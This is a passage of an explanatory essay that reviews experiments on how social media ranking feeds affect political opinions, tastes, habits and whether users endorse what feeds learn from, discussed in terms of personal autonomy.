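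The participants in this experiment were already X users, and about a tenth of what they saw before the change was hostile political content. Removing most of it warmed their feelings within a week. At least some of a feed's influence therefore weakens when the content is removed, so researchers who find no effect from turning an algorithm off can't simply assume that its effects are permanent.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants between September 2024 and February 2025. The test compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts from reputable news organizations. The other two replaced political posts with ones that defied party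 stereotypes or that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to value.

Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Only two of the five, the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news, had a statistically significant effect on their own. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. They expect a platform could achieve more, since their extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted. The effect is still tiny, and earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources found no effect on polarization.

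### Rabbit holes and followed accounts

Many people fear that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones, and that their opinions become more extreme as a result. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using a purpose-built site that looked like YouTube and had real videos and recommendations.

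In the three experiments described in an earlier version of the paper, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose more from lists of four, watching up to five in all. Some people's lists gave both sides equal space, while others' mostly repeated the viewpoint of the video they had just watched. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the slanted lists more one-sided than YouTube's own. These lists changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions.

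In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for only 23 minutes on average. The experiments are good evidence against sudden conversion but provide much less evidence about gradual change. Liu and colleagues write that they cannot rule out effects of long-term exposure or effects on especially susceptible people.

For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. The main results come from people who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators, and who watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around the election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those of people paid to follow non-political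 creators. Part of this gap came from the non-political group moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues suspect that the payments led this group to use more social media at a time when conservative content was doing well.

The study supports the idea that followed accounts can shift opinions, although participants followed and attended to these creators because they were paid to, not because a ranked feed led them to. It also counts against a runaway feedback loop, since following political creators for months did not significantly change the political mix of what else participants watched.

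It is easier to show that feeds expose people to partisan content unevenly than to show that they change people's opinions. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 tests with automated accounts. After watching partisan videos, Republican and Democratic accounts received systematically different amounts of partisan content. Because the accounts were automated, the effect on human viewers' opinions remains unknown.

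### How large the effects are and how long they last

The X and creator experiments changed policy opinions by around 0.1 standard deviations. That is small for any one person, but political persuasion is difficult, and Chmel and colleagues judge that their effects exceed those of typical campaign outreach or partisan media in the United States. Effects on feelings towards the other party range from zero, when X users switched between whole feeds, to about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, when researchers targeted hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with three or more years of rising hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effects sound lasting, which no one has shown. The final survey took place the day after a one-week change to people's feeds.

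The evidence is weakest on whether the effects last. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people's opinions after seven weeks, while participants were still using their assigned feeds, and did not survey them again. They call the effects persistent because of the accounts people kept following, and because opinions did not move back among other users who turned the algorithm off. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says it is unknown whether the effect would grow or fade over a longer time. Stray and colleagues measured opinions after several months, but the extension was still running.

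In the creator experiment, the effects on opinions were weaker in January 2025, after the quizzes had ended, than at election time. But when participants chose causes to donate to, those who had followed the progressive creators still favored liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups did.

The direction of the effect may not last either. X has changed its ranking since 2023, and a feed that promoted different posts could shift opinions to the left or in no consistent direction.

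### Why a changed opinion can still be one's own

Autonomy depends partly on a person's reasons, and we can learn little about those reasons from a shift in average opinion. Suppose two women both rank crime higher after seven weeks on a ranked feed. One read accurate reports and looked up the figures, while the other saw the same few alarming videos many times. They would give the same survey answer, but only the first changed her view for a good reason.

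Social media can also leave people better informed. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany, in which researchers asked some participants to follow two reliable news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. This improved their knowledge and the accuracy of their beliefs. If a ranked feed had introduced people to those accounts, any opinions they changed as a result would have been formed by the feed, and would rest on better information than their old ones.

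X's ranked feed in 2023 gives more cause for concern, since it replaced many posts from news organizations with posts from activists and entertainers. But activists are sometimes right, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether people's new opinions rested on true beliefs, or whether people would keep those opinions after learning how the posts had reached them. The chronological feed also carried posts from activists, journalists and friends, so the experiment compared two sets of influences and did not show what people would think without any.

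The averages also don't show who changed. A difference of 5.5 percentage points could mean that about one person in 18 changed their mind about the Trump investigations and no one else did, or that many people moved in both directions. Daniel therefore couldn't tell from the study whether his feed had changed his vote. Even if he found out that it had, he would still have to ask whether his reasons were good and whether following those accounts counts as endorsing their influence. The answer to the second question depends on the theory of autonomy.

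## Do feeds change tastes and habits?

Ruth's interest in pottery and Ines's late-night viewing would not show up in a political survey. To show that a feed changed Ruth's taste, researchers would have to measure how much she likes pottery, not only how much of it she watches. They would also have to compare her with similar people whose feeds never showed pottery, and check whether she still chooses it once her feed stops showing it. Most studies of recommendations do one or two of these.

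### Ratings that follow the prediction

The most direct evidence on liking comes from laboratory experiments in which people saw a predicted rating before giving their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues reported that predicted ratings influenced how people rated films, and warned that these ratings might then be less useful for recommending films to others.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three such experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In one, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some viewers that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5 out of 5, and told others 4.5. They had made up both numbers. Viewers who saw the low number gave the episode 2.78 on average, and those who saw the high number gave it 3.48. When the researchers described the system as an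 early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, on jokes, each point added to the displayed prediction raised people's ratings by about a third of a point.

It is less clear that anyone enjoyed the sitcom more. Some viewers saw the number only after the episode, too late to affect how much they enjoyed it, and the gap was about as large (2.88 against 3.43). So at least part of the effect is on how people judge or report an experience they have already had. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same team found that the effect arises partly because the prediction and the rating use the same scale. Showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number weakened the effect but did not remove it.

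The team has described the effect in two ways. The 2013 paper treats the predicted rating shown to viewers as an anchor for a preference they construct on the spot, while *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the viewers' own ratings as distorted reports of what they really think. If the second description is right, the experiments show a problem with ratings, not a change in taste. In either case, the experiments measured reported liking rather than later choices, and video feeds don't usually display predicted ratings.

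### What people try, and what they go on liking

Field experiments show that recommendations change what people consume. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the system rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films in one group, only asked users about films in another, and left the rest alone. Over six months, people watched 1.2% of the films left alone. Being asked about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and having it recommended raised it by 1.8.

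Recommendations also moved people's expectations towards the site's predictions, mainly for films they had been unsure about. This looks more like discovery than a change of taste. Aridor and colleagues also found evidence that people learn about similar films from watching one. Someone's later choices can therefore shift because she knows more about what she likes, even if her tastes stay the same.

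A much larger experiment had a similar limitation. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, some saw a shelf of podcasts chosen to match their music listening, while others saw podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised podcast streams by 29%, from about 8 to 10 per 100 people. Among people who streamed any podcasts, it made the mix of categories about 11.5% less diverse.

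Personalization also led to about 10% more streams from parts of the app that the experiment had left unchanged, and made those streams slightly less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may therefore affect preferences. But the shelf disappeared once a user had streamed anything, so someone who discovered a show there would have to return to it elsewhere in the app, such as through search or her library. The extra streams could be more episodes of shows that people had found on the shelf. The researchers measured consumption and did not ask people what they liked.

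*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) tested whether recommendations changed listeners' attitudes toward electronic music, and whether any change lasted after the recommendations stopped. The study recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about the genre. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks, then no mixes for another four. Their openness to the genre had risen by the end of the mixes, but a month later it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. A test of implicit associations, which people make without deliberating, showed slightly less positive associations with the genre after the mixes and again a month later. Every participant received mixes, so the study can't separate the effect of the music from the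 effect of answering the same questionnaire six times.

The half of participants who received more varied mixes looked up the tracks more often, sometimes after sessions that most of the group had disliked. A feed that counted these lookups as engagement could have given them more of what they disliked.

Repeated exposure probably affects musical taste. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a study of listeners on the streaming service Deezer, cites evidence that people like music more as it becomes familiar, up to a peak, after which they like it less. This pattern differs from that of the simulated users whose interest in an item could grow forever.

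Film ratings also give some reason to doubt that recommenders steadily narrow people's tastes. Rystrøm's *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation* describes a 2014 analysis by Nguyen and colleagues in which the range of content MovieLens users encountered narrowed slightly over time, but less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. Nobody assigned users to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

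More recent data from the same site suggest that film tastes are fairly stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, looked at people who had rated a film years earlier and later told MovieLens they had not seen it. Their guesses about how they would rate the film correlated at 0.67 with their earlier, apparently forgotten ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this agreement comes from films that nearly everyone likes and from people who give generous ratings. The finding doesn't rule out gradual influence, but it would be surprising if recommendations were constantly remaking these people's tastes.

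### What short-video studies have measured

TikTok is closer to the feeds that worry people, but recent studies of it have mostly measured viewing or the feed itself. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analyzed TikTok users' data and found that people spend much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but that those topics change often. It also reports that users' interests never settle and that recommendations don't immediately reflect what someone has just done. These findings count against the idea that a few seconds of attention lock a viewer into one subject, but they don't show whether the feed caused the changes in topic or followed them.

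*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used accounts controlled by researchers to test how TikTok's feed responds to chosen signals. It found that users may struggle to stop the feed from showing content they no longer want. Marking a video "Not Interested" worked best, but TikTok puts that option where people are unlikely to find it. A user's viewing record could therefore suggest a taste she has already lost. How long such findings hold is uncertain, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier tests of this kind were hard to reproduce and went out of date quickly.

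### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

The evidence on habits is stronger. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much social media use comes from habit and poor self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and recorded their screen time with an app on their Android phones. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

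For three weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. The table shows how much less these participants used the apps than the control group did.

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks after payment ended | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

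Allcott and colleagues take the lasting reduction as a sign of habit formation, which in economics means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. This definition covers more than acting on a familiar cue. A woman who rediscovered novels during the paid weeks and kept reading them afterward would also show a lasting reduction. Habit formation is not necessarily bad, since practicing the piano today can make a person keener to practice tomorrow.

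To find out whether people wanted to use the apps less, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. Someone content with her own use would have little reason to pay for a limit, but Ines might well pay to be able to decide in the afternoon how much she could use the apps at midnight.

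People in the control group also underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. People offered the payment correctly predicted that its effect would last. Cutting down early might have made the paid weeks easier, but they hardly did so, although they learned of the payment three weeks in advance. They seem to have understood that their use was habit-forming but not to have planned for it.

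The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate the long-run effect of self-control problems, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. From the time limits, they estimated a direct effect of 22 minutes a day. Because each day's extra use also increases demand on later days, the model's total is 48 minutes, or 31% of all use. That total depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to costs. The estimate also varied widely between participants. It was below 10 minutes for 22% of them and above 100 minutes for 13%.

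The participants were volunteers, and the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble American adults increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

Later work supports the view that cutting back helps people modestly. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) compare their payment experiment with studies in which people gave up a platform. The payment improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In a study published in 2025, five additional weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05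 standard deviations. The brief also cites forthcoming research by Joshi, Kaur and Song, in which college students reported fewer behaviors associated with addiction after a digital wellness program. Short video has spread widely since 2020, so the 31% estimate may not fit today's apps.

### Is it the ranking, the app or other people?

These habit studies don't isolate the effect of ranking. The payment and the limits changed how much time people spent in whole apps, and a web browser has no ranked feed of its own. More than 70% of the participants in the 2020 experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, but they may have been looking for a message from a friend. Stray and colleagues add that the effects of social media also depend on how an app displays content and which controls it offers.

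People's habits also depend on who else uses a platform. Allcott and colleagues' brief describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) suggesting that some people stay on a platform they would prefer didn't exist, because they would miss out if they left while others stayed. They might open the app just as often if its feed were chronological.

Experiments that replaced the whole feed come closer to isolating the effect of ranking. Turning on X's ranked feed increased engagement, and Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent much less time on those platforms. So ranking can increase use while it is turned on. To show that it also creates a habit that lasts after the ranked feed is gone, researchers would have to give some people a ranked feed for several weeks, move everyone to the same chronological feed, and see whether those people still opened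 the app more often than everyone else.

Even then, extra use might only mean that the ranked feed was better. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that would make people, choosing in advance, want more time in an app from features that would make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise engagement, and they call for more work on telling them apart. Ranking could well have both effects on the same person. Ines might always choose the ranked feed over a chronological one and still want it to stop after ten minutes.

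### The dispute over "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues call social media addictive because their evidence shows both habit formation and self-control problems, the combination many economists define as addiction. Psychiatrists use the word more narrowly. The DSM-5, their main American diagnostic manual, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction in which people keep gambling despite harm and have difficulty controlling it. The manual does not recognize social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it.

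The comparison with gambling has some support. Many participants said they had trouble putting down their phones or lost sleep because of them, and 41% reported experiencing at least one of the more severe signs of addiction often or always. But the economic definition requires no minimum level of harm, so it can cover anything people repeatedly do somewhat more than they planned. The milder signs in the survey included using a phone to relax before sleep. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

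The addiction label also matters outside research. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. But the label does little to answer the question of autonomy. Someone can lack control over a habit without having a disorder, and calling all heavy users addicts would misdescribe the 42% of participants who did not want to change how much they used their phones.

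### Which claims the evidence supports

Experiments firmly support the claims that recommendations change what people try and that seeing a predicted rating changes the rating they give. There is also good evidence that social media use partly sustains itself and that many adults use it more than they would choose in advance. We can only infer that ranked feeds give people lasting new tastes, or that ranking is what makes the apps habit-forming. The inference about tastes is reasonable, because people can't come to like something they never encounter, and familiarity often increases liking. But Ruth has been making pots for a year, far longer than any of these experiments lasted, and her evening class and her own wheel may now be doing more than the feed to keep her interested.

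## Do users endorse the choices that feeds learn from?

People endorse a choice if they approve of it on reflection. Feeds learn mostly from what people do, and people don't always endorse what they do. Ruth would gladly ask her feed for more pottery, but Ines would never ask hers for more videos after midnight, even though it treats her viewing record as a request for them. Several recent studies have compared what users say they want or value with the choices that feeds learn from, or with the posts that feeds pick as a result.

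### Which tweets people wanted to see

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension collect the top ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) shuffled the two sets together and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and reported the average ratings in the 2023 version of the paper.

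| Tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Political | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when they have the ranked feed, which suggests that they prefer it. But when asked, users showed little preference for it, and they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. The political tweets in the ranked feed expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Across all tweets, the ranked feed's selection also made people feel worse about their political opponents.

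This gap is real but modest. An average of 0.5 could come from, for example, 60% "yes" answers, 30% "indifferent" and 10% "no", so people seem to have wanted much of what either feed showed them. Almost a quarter of the tweets in each feed also appeared in the other, which makes the feeds look more alike. The participants were not typical Twitter users, since 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. They also rated every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past.

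### What people value and what makes them reply

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values that posts expressed. The researchers checked which values made a post from an account the person followed more likely to appear in that person's ranked feed.

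They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's values and the values in the posts come in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across all posts from the accounts people followed, the correlation was 0.30, with no difference between the parties, so people evidently follow accounts that broadly share their values. Across the posts that the ranked feed promoted from those accounts, it was −0.15. The algorithm favored posts about tradition, security and obeying rules over posts about caring and dependability.

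| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranked feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she objects to may therefore see more of them and argue with those too. The same may happen to the woman who spent twenty minutes quarreling about a parking ban.

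Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is thin, because the researchers analyzed only 961 engagements by 149 people, and if 6.8% were replies, that is about 65. Another explanation is that the algorithm favors posts that are popular across X, which the researchers found fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A Democrat could then receive posts she dislikes without ever having replied to one. In a replication, the match between promoted posts and users' values was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so only the finding about Democrats is secure.

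In the study, likes and reposts, which tended to match users' values, were far more common than replies. The mismatch seems to come more from how a feed weights different reactions than from a general attraction to content people oppose. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the finding in its summary by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

X may also have reduced the problem since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who agreed that predicted replies had been the largest source of posts that provoke anger. He said that in July 2026 X began giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut anger-provoking posts about tenfold.

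### Feeds that young adults designed

Both of these studies started from feeds that platforms had already ranked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) instead had people aged 18 to 24 build feeds themselves. Participants spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but had not engaged with the high-quality posts any more.

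In interviews, 20 of them then arranged a feed for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. They could choose from 15 real Facebook posts and had to explain which values guided them. They most often wanted the feed to be balanced and accurate. The researchers compared each feed with the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook.

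The participants' feeds resembled the engagement list less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds would, on average, have matched the list as well as random ones, so they must have tended to put the most engaging posts low down or leave them out.

The study is weak evidence of how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four people who did not. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post one coin or less. This test is lenient, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins. The engagement list was also the same for everyone, whereas a real feed would have adapted to each user.

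More importantly, participants were designing a feed for someone else. Two deliberately imitated an engagement-optimized feed because they imagined themselves running a social media company, which suggests that the answers depended on how people understood their role. A person may also think an 18-year-old should see both sides of an argument without wanting to see both herself. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It let people weight the values in a feed, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants, and also found that the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

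### How viewing can rise while its value falls

A platform that measured only engagement could easily miss all this, even if it wanted to please its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to the host of a party who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or he may be hoping the host will move the bowl. If the host judges only by how fast the chips disappear, he will refill the bowl in both cases.

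Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

Four quantities determine what happens:

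- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, she sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she goes on watching for as long as each one hooks the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. The expected length of the session and its expected net value are therefore

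$$
\text{Length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}
$$

as long as the value is not negative. If it would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

As an invented example, suppose that each video is worth 2 to Ines while she is interested, that the sleep it displaces is worth 1, and that after each video there is a 90% chance that she wants another. If no video ever hooks her impulsive self, she watches ten on average and gains 1 from each, or 10 in total. Now suppose the platform finds videos that hook her impulsive self 80% of the time but are otherwise no better. She watches four more on average and loses 1 on each, because she is no longer interested and they still displace sleep. The total value to her falls to 6, a 40% drop, even though she watches 40% more videos.

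| Change to the feed | *p* | *q* | Videos watched | Net value to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish videos | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 14 |

The second and fourth rows show the same average viewing, but one feed is worth more than twice as much to her as the other, so the platform can't tell from time spent which of the two it has built. In the third row, the evening has no net value to her, and if the videos became any more moreish she would stop opening the app. The platform would see her viewing double and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

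Other qualities usually vary along with moreishness. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching, in which case some extra moreishness leaves the user better off. Engagement can also mislead without any inner conflict. Someone who wants to fix a radiator might watch six long videos because no short one is available, and on reflection she would endorse every minute.

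Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell these cases apart. A platform could survey people after sessions and check whether changes that raise engagement lower satisfaction. It could also suggest a break during a session, which should make little difference to people who still want to watch but should help those who have had enough to stop. Or it could check whether fewer people open the app while the remaining users' sessions get longer.

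The model is idealized because it assumes people correctly predict how long they will stay. In the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, people slightly underestimated their future use, so a real Ines might keep opening the app after it had stopped being worth it. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, a philosophical assumption that viewing data cannot confirm.

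### Do people mean what they say they want?

Stated preferences may be only aspirations. Many people would like to be the sort of person who watches documentaries, but they save documentaries and don't watch them. If a feed gave them what they asked for, they might be bored.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this in an experiment with 6,488 people. They first asked a separate group of people how much they would "actually" want to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained a recommender on each kind of answer. The participants then reacted to 42 posts and received either a recommendation from one of these recommenders or a random one. The recommender trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while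 the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal.

Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the share who chose the article.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
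|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The objection is partly right, since people given what they ideally wanted were less keen to read it and enjoyed it less. But they were also more satisfied afterward and said they would pay about 19% more for the service. If they hadn't really wanted such articles, they should have found that out by reading one. Still, each person read only one article and nobody had to pay, so their answers after reading could also be aspirational. People who act on such wishes provide firmer evidence, like the many participants in the digital addiction experiment who set screen-time limits and kept them.

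The experiment also supports the worry that answers depend on wording, but the two wordings led to recommendations with different and largely predictable effects, which would be surprising if wording only added noise. "Actually want" and "ideally want" seem to refer to different things. Asking what people ideally want comes closer to asking about a second-order desire. Milli and colleagues' question, whether people want to be shown such tweets, is more ambiguous, since a person could sincerely answer yes about a guilty pleasure. Researchers who want to know what people endorse have to choose their question carefully, because not every stated preference is an endorsement.

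People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this by never labeling posts as divisive or unreliable in the survey and by having participants design for an imaginary person. However, designing for someone else moves the answers further from what participants want for themselves.

Some of the results are hard to explain as attempts to look good. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets shown to each person by that person's own ratings, hostility towards the person's side fell, but the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People trying to seem fair-minded would presumably have rated those attacks low too. In Epstein and colleagues' study, people's declared values also matched what they liked and reposted, although reposts are public and may also be partly for show. People probably still flatter themselves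 somewhat in all these answers, most of all in those about broad values, since few will say that caring for others is unimportant to them.

### Would people choose echo chambers?

If people mostly want to hear from their own side, a feed that follows their stated wishes could isolate them more than one that follows their clicks. Milli and colleagues' reordering gives this fear some support. They kept the ten tweets that each person rated highest out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side.

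The researchers avoided this by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those without hostility towards political opponents. Hostile content fell sharply, and people did not see more from their own side than in the other feeds. Ties are common with only three possible ratings, so a platform could often do this without overruling anybody's answers. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had supplied about half of it. People might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

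Stated preferences need not produce echo chambers, however. The feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants built had about as wide a mix of political sources as the engagement list, and one participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side on purpose. But these young adults were choosing on behalf of someone else from a deliberately balanced set of posts, so the result doesn't show that stated preferences usually avoid echo chambers. Milli and colleagues also mention a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favor their political side more deliberately than they favor their race or religion.

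Someone could decide on reflection that she wants to hear only from people who agree with her. A feed that showed her only those people would be following a preference she endorses. But it might also leave her worse informed, and so less able to notice when her reasons are bad. Her autonomy therefore depends on more than endorsement.

### What the gap shows about autonomy

These studies give good evidence that engagement is an unreliable guide to what people endorse, especially for political posts and for reactions such as replies. This weakens the common defense that feeds merely give people what they want. A platform that shows a woman more of the posts she argues with may be deferring only to her temper. But engagement can still be informative, since likes and reposts on X fit people's values fairly well, and Twitter users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall.

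The gap also doesn't show that the feed formed the impulse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users' preferences never change, and the gap appears anyway. Someone who could never resist the gossip magazines at the supermarket checkout will click on gossip in a feed and may regret it there too. She had that weakness before she used the feed. The feed can still affect her autonomy by increasing how often she acts on an impulse she disowns, perhaps from once a week to a hundred times, but that is a different problem from forming the impulse.

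Conversely, a preference can come entirely from a feed and still match what the user says they want. Ruth clicks on pottery videos, says she wants them and is glad that she wants them. Daniel engages with posts about immigration and regards his concern about it as his own. A survey comparing their engagement with their stated preferences would show no mismatch for either of them, and it could not distinguish Ruth's interest from that of someone who grew up in a potter's family.

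For the same reason, a gap that closes is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of the political posts in Daniel's feed are about immigration, and he would like 30%. A year later, a survey finds that he is getting the share he wants. The platform may have asked him and cut the share to 30%, or it may have changed nothing and he may have come to want 60%. The platform could report the same improvement in user satisfaction in either case.

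Records of what Daniel wanted at the start would show which side had moved, but not why. He might have come to care more about immigration because of the feed, because of events in his town, or because of arguments he would have found convincing anywhere. Researchers would have to assign different feeds at random, ask people repeatedly what they want, and examine the reasons they give to separate these explanations.

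Even a first survey may come too late to record what people wanted before the feed influenced them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranked feed may gradually shape the chronological feed they compared it with, because it influences whom people follow, as the experiment on X found. The ranked feed may also shape people's survey answers. Someone who has used one for ten years reports her current preferences, and if the feed has already brought them into line with what it shows her, she will report no gap between the two.

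## What do theories of autonomy say about feed-formed preferences?

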